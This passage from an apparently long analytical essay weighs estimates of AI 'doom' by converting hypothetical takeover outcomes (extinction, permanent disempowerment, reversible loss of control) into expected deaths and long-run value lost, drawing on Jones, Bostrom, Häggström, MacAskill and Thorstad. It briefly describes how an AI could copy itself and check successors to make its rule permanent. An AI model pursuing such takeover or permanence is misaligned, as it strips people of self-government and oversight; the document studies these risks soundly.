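9% + (0.3 × 4%) = 10.2%

The expected loss is then 8.6% plus 10.2% times the chosen fraction.

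| Loss to each survivor under permanent AI rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| A tenth as bad as death | 9.6% |
| A quarter as bad | 11.2% |
| Half as bad | 13.7% |
| As bad as death | 18.8% |

Once the fraction passes 56%, outcome C contributes more to the total than extinction does.

One way to choose the fraction is to ask people how many years of life they would give up to avoid AI rule. Someone with 40 years left who would give up four of them considers AI rule a tenth as bad as death. Health researchers ask similar questions about illness. In a study that Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People may be just as reluctant to give up years of life for political freedom, but the study didn't cover that.

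The fraction could be negative if AI rulers cured diseases and ended poverty. If it were minus one half, the forecaster's expected loss would drop to 3.5%. The fraction could also exceed one if life under AI rule were worse than death.

Temporary loss of control adds less to the expected loss. People regain control in outcomes D and E, and the survivors of these outcomes make up 11.2% of people alive today in expectation. If they spent ten of their remaining 40 years under AI rule, and life was a quarter worse during those years, the expected loss would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

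### How much risk growth is worth

Economists also count what people would gain if AI went well. The best-known calculation is in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper by the Stanford economist Jones (2023), who asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a revised version in 2024.

In its simpler model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing all humans. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up". He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the growth exceeds the expected loss of life:

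10% > 1% × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption)

The ratio starts at six, below the threshold of ten, so society should begin. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing as the last, which economists call logarithmic utility. The ratio then rises from six to ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold:

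6 + ln(55) ≈ 10

That takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, the ratio reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start under either assumption, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

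In Jones's second model, the only risk of extinction comes when society adopts AI. Everyone either dies then or enjoys faster growth from then on. In one case, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and in the other, consumption becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

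| Wellbeing from each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify far more risk. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change life expectancy.

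Doom in this model means that every human dies. But Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each individual faces the same risk either way. His limits should therefore be compared with expected deaths, which can change the decision. Suppose AI brought infinite consumption but did not lengthen lives, and each doubling of consumption added half as much to wellbeing as the last. The limit on acceptable risk would then be 7.1%. The imaginary forecaster would accept the gamble based on the 5% chance of extinction, but refuse it based on expected deaths of 8.6%. Both figures include futures in which nobody builds dangerous AI, so the risk from going ahead would be higher. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths, which would lower the limits.

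A survivable disaster would raise the acceptable probability of failure. Suppose failure means a takeover that kills half of humanity, while the other half live as they would have without AI. Each failure then does half as much damage, and the 4.9% limit rises to about 9.3%:

4.9 ÷ (100 − 0.5 × 95.1) ≈ 9.3%

Here 100 is the value of success and 95.1 is the value of never using AI. If nobody died and incomes stayed the same, the limit would be 100%, because the model includes only consumption and survival. A reader who thinks losing self-government is bad in itself would have to add a term for it.

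Jones also counts people born later, at a discount, so his method does not measure only the loss to people alive today. In the infinite-consumption case, discounting the future less lowers the middle row's limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, discounting less raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too.

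The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds. A coding error affected the extension's original results on pausing, and a correction in August 2025 showed that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

### Disempowerment in the definition but not in the sum

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner (2025), defines doom more broadly, as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The version from April 2026 divides the path to doom into four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals conflict with human flourishing, and, if they don't at first, whether it fails to correct them when circumstances change. If every answer has a 50% chance of being yes, the probability of doom is

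(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 19%

Growiec and Prettner define "takeover" as any transfer of the most important decisions to AI that people cannot interfere with, even if the AI shares human goals. They think only such a transfer would produce explosive growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Their best outcome, "cornucopia", therefore also ends human self-government. If all four probabilities are 50%, people lose control in 25% of futures, and a quarter of those turn out well. Someone who minds losing control for its own sake would count a loss even in the futures that turn out well.

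The definition includes disempowerment, but the welfare calculation does not count it separately. Growiec and Prettner multiply wellbeing from consumption by the chance that humanity is still alive, so a disempowered population that kept its income would score the same as a free one. If people survived with their incomes intact in a third of the futures that make up the 19%, the risk to enter in the formula would be about 13%.

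The published estimates they use for comparison mix definitions too. They list the superforecasters' 0.38%, which covers only extinction, alongside Hinton's and Amodei's figures. They also describe Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction, though his estimate is for existential catastrophe.

Growiec and Prettner, unlike Jones, allow disaster to happen long after AI takes over. A system might serve people well for decades while pollution or some other side effect of growth built up, and then fail to change course. Or it might stop working and leave people to rebuild with whatever technology they still understood, which might or might not be an existential catastrophe. If the planner discounts the future, rapid growth now can outweigh even certain extinction later. This makes more sense when only people alive today count, since an extinction in 2200 would kill none of them unless medicine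 had greatly extended their lives.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that if wellbeing has a ceiling, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI at all if some risk remained. Without a ceiling, the planner might build it despite the risk, but would still pay heavily to reduce that risk. They also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Counting some doom outcomes as survivable would lower the amount worth paying, but there would still be reason to pay unless nearly all doom outcomes were survivable and comfortable.

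### Bostrom's case for accepting the gamble

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades, but a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure ageing.

Bostrom supposes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. People could then expect to live for roughly another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007), compared with 40 if nobody builds it. If failure kills everyone immediately, with probability x, building it raises life expectancy as long as

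(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if those years were also twice as good as life today.

These limits apply to a disaster that kills everyone. In a footnote, Bostrom says his probability of doom could instead stand for the expected share of people who die. He adds the acceptable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence might be as high as 100%, since it might not kill everyone. The table shows what happens if failure kills half of humanity, the share Greenblatt expects on average.

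| What failure does to people alive now | Highest acceptable chance of failure if success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 97% | 33% |
| Kills half, and the rest live another 40 years | 98.6% | 50% |
| Kills half, and the rest live as long as they would after success | 100% | 67% |

The definition of failure hardly matters for the larger gain, because 1,400 extra years outweigh almost any loss. For the smaller gain, the limit doubles between the top and bottom rows. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 40% would refuse the gamble if they expected a takeover to kill everyone, but accept it if they expected half of humanity to survive.

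An average over everybody's life expectancy also ignores how the years are shared out. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each, the average would still rise:

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years

Few people would call that an improvement on 40 years for everyone. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His later models partly address the problem by treating each extra year as worth less than the one before.

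Those models also allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In the simplest version, if the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%, according to the tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If safety research achieves nothing, launching at once is best in the model even at a 95% risk. Discounting future years by 3% a year favours more caution, and never launching is then best at a 50% risk that cannot be reduced. Bostrom's overall advice is to move quickly towards the ability to build superintelligence and then pause briefly, perhaps for months or a few years, before fully deploying it.

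These delays are probably too short, because the model overestimates how many people die during the wait. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. But he also reports 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of humanity. Most people alive now will die decades from now, so far fewer will die in the first years of waiting than the model assumes. Putting 0.8% into the same formula lengthens the eight-month delay to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the best delay would still be years rather than months.

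### What existing people want

Several readers objected that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. The commenter argued that almost any politician would call this a terrible catastrophe, even though it would barely change a sum of life-years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste safely. He thought governments' decisions came closer to benefiting existing people than to weighing all possible future people equally.

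Present-generation accounting can include people's wishes for their descendants without giving any weight to the descendants themselves. If everyone considered the end of humanity 1.5 times as bad as their own death, outcome A would contribute 7.5% instead of 5% to the imaginary forecaster's expected loss, raising the total from 8.6% to 11.1%. People who also want humanity to govern itself, or to reach other stars, would add some loss for outcome C.

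The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people who are ill or old might answer differently. If he is right, a calculation that favors the gamble for everyone uses preferences that somebody thinks people should have instead of their actual ones.

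### Who may take the risk

Häggström's main objection, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), is about consent. He describes a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping over a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. The passenger can refuse, but people outside the AI companies cannot refuse the risk from AI. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

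The comparison with surgery is weak on this point, because a patient normally decides about an operation on their own body. A superintelligence would operate on everyone at once, and people have different reasons to want it. If success added 20 years to each person's life, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, and someone with 60 years left only 25%:

1 − 10/30 ≈ 67%

1 − 60/80 = 25%

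Jones adds that poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people, so they have reason to accept more risk. Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the sick, the old and the poor have the least to lose.

The people who decide may belong to none of these groups. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually low fear of existential risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more.

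The strongest answer to Häggström is that delay also leads to deaths, and the people who die waiting haven't consented to that either. A ban on superintelligence would impose a choice on a dying patient just as much as a launch would. Bostrom adds that attempts to pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less cautious countries.

Many people think killing someone is morally different from failing to save them, so they would not treat the two decisions as equal. Delay can also save lives on balance. If waiting a year lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, it would save 160 million people in expectation, while about 62 million would die during that year. Not all of those deaths would be due to the delay, because superintelligence would have prevented them only if it had worked and treatments had arrived in time. Once another year of research lowers the risk by less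 than about 0.8 percentage points, waiting loses more lives than it saves, even if a majority still prefers to wait.

Informed consent would also require voters to know what they were risking. A 75-year-old told only that there was a 20% chance of doom might refuse because they pictured their grandchildren dying. They might agree if told that most of that 20% consisted of outcomes in which people live comfortably under AI rule, though someone who valued self-government above long life might still refuse.

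## Expected loss over the long-run future

*Longtermist accounting* measures loss mainly by the value forgone across the whole future, including the lives of people who may never be born. By this measure, AI rule could be among the worst outcomes even if people live comfortably under it and have few complaints.

The best-known argument for counting this way comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a war that kills everyone. Most people, he believed, see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, the first 5,000 years would take up

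(5,000 ÷ 1 billion) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.4 seconds

The survivors of the 99% war might still have the rest of the day. After the other war, nobody would.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, while others care more about the highest achievements in science, art and justice, most of which probably lie in the future. They might disagree about permanent disempowerment, though. Confining people to one solar system would lose nearly all the happiness that could have existed. Someone who cares more about the highest achievements might think one solar system has room for them, although people could hardly build a fully just society under rulers they can't hold to account.

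Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended the argument to space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them would cost more than 10 trillion potential lives. This sounds like a reason to hurry, but Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of delay lose only a tiny fraction of the total, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years:

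1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

In the title, "astronomical waste" refers to the value lost through delay, but later writers often use the phrase to mean losing the future altogether, according to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*.

A disaster from which humanity recovers is a delay in this sense. If AI systems killed a fifth of humanity, 1.6 billion people would die, but if this set civilization back by 1,000 years, the long-run loss would equal that from an increase in existential risk of only 0.0001 percentage points. Permanent disempowerment is more like extinction, because people would permanently lose access to the galaxies.

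### Two totals for one forecaster

In the imaginary forecaster's outcomes A, B and C, AI systems take permanent control of nearly everything within reach. Suppose that value grows in proportion to resources, and that whatever the AI systems do with theirs is worth nothing. Each outcome then destroys almost all the value of the future, however many people it kills. Outcomes D and E cost next to nothing, because people regain control. As a share of what humanity could otherwise have had, the expected loss is

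5% + 4% + 9% = 18%

This equals the forecaster's probability of takeover. Half of it comes from outcome C, which added nothing to the 8.6% expected deaths.

Now suppose that a future confined to the solar system keeps 90% of the attainable value, and that the survivors in outcome B eventually rebuild their numbers. B and C then lose only a tenth:

5% + (4% × 0.1) + (9% × 0.1) = 6.3%

Outcome C's share of the loss falls from a half to a seventh, and extinction's share rises from 28% to 79%. Outcome C contributes more to the loss than extinction does if a solar-system future keeps less than 44% of the value.

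### How much value one solar system can hold

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, offers a way to choose that percentage. It measures the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble between extinction and the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Someone who thinks a solar-system future keeps 90% of the value should find it as good as a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who would need better odds to take the gamble values the solar-system future at more than 90%.

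People who think value grows in proportion to resources have to accept much worse odds. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people in our solar system. About 10²² stars are within reach, so on this view the utopia would have only a minute fraction of the best future's value. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed utopia of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this can seem fanatical.

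They argue that most ceilings on value don't solve this problem, even though a ceiling means that extra galaxies eventually add little. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains many alien civilizations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to its resources. To help, the ceiling would have to apply only to the difference humanity makes. Even then, if good and bad things count towards separate ceilings, a civilization spread across every reachable star could lose more than half its value by putting one star's worth of resources to bad use.

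These are difficulties for anyone who wants a consistent theory, but they are weaker reasons for an ordinary reader to accept the gamble, since a theory that ranks near-certain extinction above a utopia is also flawed.

Someone who is unsure could average several views. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, the utopia is worth 0.01% of the best future on one view and 80% on two others, for an average of 53%. If people under AI rule lived as well as people in the utopia, the forecaster's expected loss would be

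5% + 13% × (1 − 0.53) ≈ 11%

The average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think more plausible methods give extra weight to the view without a ceiling, which would bring the total closer to 18%.

### Whether civilization would recover

Outcome D causes little long-run loss only if people recover. Thorstad writes in *High Risk, Low Reward* that civilization "likely would" be rebuilt even after a war that killed 99% of people. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is less confident. In a 2022 article from the Prindle Institute, he says civilization could easily withstand a few nuclear weapons, but that a large nuclear war would test it, and that humanity's long-term survival would be at stake if global civilization failed.

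Outcome D kills far fewer people than Parfit's 99% war. But if there were a 10% chance that humanity never recovered from it, D would add 0.4 percentage points to the long-run loss:

4% × 10% = 0.4%

People might also recover but build a worse society. MacAskill points out that a catastrophe short of extinction could destroy today's democracies, and he expects the culture that followed to be less trusting and less open-minded. If this permanently lowered the value of the future by a tenth, it would add about another 0.4 points. The shock might also make people more careful, but he thinks this effect is limited because Covid-19 left the world little better prepared for another pandemic. Adding 0.8 points would barely change a total of 18% but would raise a total of 6.3% by about an eighth.

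### What a future run by AI might be worth

The 18% figure also depends on the assumption that AI systems waste the galaxies they take. The forum essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* questions this from a utilitarian standpoint. If beings matter because they are conscious or have preferences, it matters little in itself whether their preferences resemble ours. If an AI civilization were worth half as much as a human one, the forecaster's long-run loss would fall from 18% to 9%. If it were worth just as much, the loss would be zero, although expected deaths among people alive today would still be 8.6%.

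MacAskill notes that people who consider an AI takeover bad for the long term need to believe that the AI civilization would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilization is better than none. AI systems might fill the galaxies with paperclips, with simulations of their enemies being tortured, or with a strange but flourishing society of their own. He hopes developers can make the better outcomes more likely, but adds that people who fail badly enough at alignment to lose control have probably also failed to give the AI systems good goals.

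Extinction from other causes may lose less than it seems to, because somebody else might fill the gap. If a pandemic killed every human but spared most other mammals, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If no life on Earth did, he sees roughly a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Taking both chances as 50%, the probability that nobody replaces us is

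0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If the species or aliens that replaced humans were as good as humans, a pandemic that killed everyone would reduce the future's value by only a quarter. AI systems that took over would probably keep any aliens out. If the AI civilization was worthless, the loss from a takeover that everyone survived could therefore be four times as large as the loss from the pandemic. In Parfit's comparison, extinction is far worse than any disaster with survivors, and this calculation reverses that order. However, it depends on guesses about species that haven't evolved and aliens that nobody has observed.

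### Futures that fall short without a takeover

Both totals depend on the assumption that humanity reaches its potential if it keeps control. *Better Futures* argues that humanity will probably fall short even then. MacAskill breaks the value of the future into two factors. *Surviving* is the chance of avoiding a future worth almost nothing, and *Flourishing* is the share of the best feasible value that humanity can expect if it does survive. He suggests 80% for *Surviving* and 10% for *Flourishing*.

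If outcomes A, B and C are all worth nothing, the forecaster's figure for Surviving is 82%. With Flourishing at 10%, the possible gains are

Preventing every takeover: 18% × 10% = 1.8%

Making every other future as good as possible: 82% × 90% = 73.8%

The second gain is 41 times the first. The forecaster expects humanity to lose nearly 92% of the value of the best feasible future, and takeovers account for less than two percentage points of that loss. Takeovers still remove 18% of the value humanity can realistically expect, so the forecaster has to state which baseline a loss is measured against.

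MacAskill expects such a low figure for Flourishing because a society could make a terrible moral mistake without noticing. It might own and mistreat huge numbers of conscious digital minds, or let whoever arrives first keep the galaxies. He and Moorhouse suggest thinking of value as several qualities multiplied together, so that doing badly on one ruins the total. If there are five independent qualities, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score on each is 50% but the expected value of the future is only

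0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that no quality in this model can fall below zero, so the model leaves out futures worse than nothing. A low score also doesn't have to mean a grim life. Moorhouse notes in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that even today's world with its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value.

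The definition of Surviving also depends on values. MacAskill (2025) writes in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that humanity fails to survive in this sense if a valueless superintelligence disempowers people without killing them. Outcome C would therefore be a failure to survive if value grows with resources, but a success if a solar-system future keeps 90% of the value. He also says his argument doesn't work for people with a very high P(doom). For someone who puts Surviving and Flourishing at 10% each, preventing catastrophe and improving the other futures would each gain 9%.

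Catastrophes may also be concentrated in futures that would have gone badly anyway. In another example from *Better Futures*, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world can expect 19% of the best feasible value and has a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the badly run world can expect 1% and has a 38% risk. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%, which suggests an expected loss of 2%. The true figure is about a fifth of that:

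(0.5 × 2% × 19%) + (0.5 × 38% × 1%) ≈ 0.4%

Higher risk from AI could instead go with a more valuable future. If developers can get far more from each computer chip than they do now, AI may be more dangerous, but a good future could also be far richer. MacAskill thinks the effect on danger is probably stronger, though he calls this debatable.

### Risk that never goes away

David Thorstad, who also reviewed the six-step argument, accepts for the sake of argument that existential risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that this makes reducing the risk less valuable, because a civilization that faces high risk in every century probably won't last long enough to enjoy a vast future.

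Harris, who summarized the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, describes a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk, *r*, of being the last. If a catastrophe in any century also wipes out that century's value, the expected number of centuries is

(1 − r) ÷ r

If the forecaster's 18% risk applied to every century, humanity could expect to survive about 4.6 more centuries. Removing all the risk from this century alone would add exactly one century, raising the figure to 5.6. It would also add exactly one if the risk were 2% per century, raising the figure from 49 to 50.

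The forecaster's expected loss in this model is still 18%, but that is now one century out of 5.6, rather than 18% of a billion years or more. Temporary disasters also matter again. If outcome D deprived humanity of the equivalent of half a century, the loss would be about 9% of the expected future.

The stakes become enormous again if risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Philosophers call this the "time of perils" hypothesis. Thorstad is unconvinced by three arguments for it: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will spread to other planets. Other planets would offer little protection from misaligned AI, for example. Commenters on the summary complained that he discussed AGI only in a footnote, although it is the main reason many people expect the risk to fall. *Better Futures* explains how AI might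 lower the risk and keep it low. An AI system that enforced a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and regularly check its successors against the original, so the constitution might last indefinitely. The same methods could make AI rule over humans permanent.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even a small chance of lasting safety is enough to restore the huge stakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century, so that humanity could expect a million more centuries. That possibility alone adds

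1% × 1 million = 10,000 centuries

This is about 2,000 times the 4.6 centuries in the simple model. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk may be lower than people assume. Some calculations use the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, but another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible would average 1,000 and 10,000 expected years to get 5,500, equivalent to a yearly risk of about 0.018%, which is much closer to Ng's figure.

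The replies make it hard to dismiss the long-run future, but they also show how much its estimated size depends on the assumed probability. If the 1% were 0.01%, the stakes would be a hundred times smaller, and nobody has good evidence for either number.

Some economists also discount future wellbeing simply because it is in the future. Parfit rejected this, writing that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding at that rate actually gives about 300 million deaths, which barely weakens his objection. He thought people should discount a prediction when it is less likely to come true, not merely because it concerns a later date.

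Even a low discount rate removes the galaxies from the calculation. At 1% a year, less than 1% of the total weight falls more than 500 years from now:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

Nobody could reach another large galaxy by then, since the nearest is about 2.5 million light years away. The loss in outcome C would depend almost entirely on how well people lived under AI rule during the next few centuries.

### Futures worse than extinction

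A permanent future full of suffering could be worse than no future. Suppose one of outcome C's nine percentage points represented a future as bad as the best one is good. That point would count double, because humanity would lose the good future and also get the bad one, so the forecaster's total would rise from 18% to 19%.

The effect is far larger for people who think suffering can outweigh any amount of happiness. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. A one in 10,000 chance of it would then add about 100 percentage points to the expected loss:

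0.01% × 10,001 ≈ 100%

That is more than five times the forecaster's loss from all takeovers combined. MacAskill would give suffering roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. He also expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible things.

A probability of doom doesn't measure how bad the outcomes would be. For anyone who gives great weight to suffering, a 5% probability of doom that includes a small chance of endless torture is much worse than an 18% probability of painless extinction.

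### The forecaster's outcomes under both kinds of accounting

The table shows how many percentage points each outcome adds to the expected loss under the simplest assumptions: people recover fully from outcomes D and E, AI civilizations are worth nothing, and no future is worse than extinction. The deaths column is a share of the people alive today, while the last two columns are shares of the value humanity could otherwise have had, so the sizes of figures such as 8.6 and 6.3 can't be compared between them. The rankings of the outcomes can be compared. Extinction ranks first by deaths, and outcome C ranks first if value grows with resources.

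| Outcome | Probability | Deaths among people alive today | Long-run loss if value grows with resources | Long-run loss if a solar-system future keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Takeover that kills everyone | 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B. Permanent takeover that kills 70% | 4% | 2.8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| C. Permanent takeover with almost no deaths | 9% | about 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| D. Reversed loss of control that kills 20% | 4% | 0.8 | about 0 | about 0 |
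| E. Reversed loss of control with few deaths | 8% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| F. None of these | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 8.6 | 18 | 6.3 |
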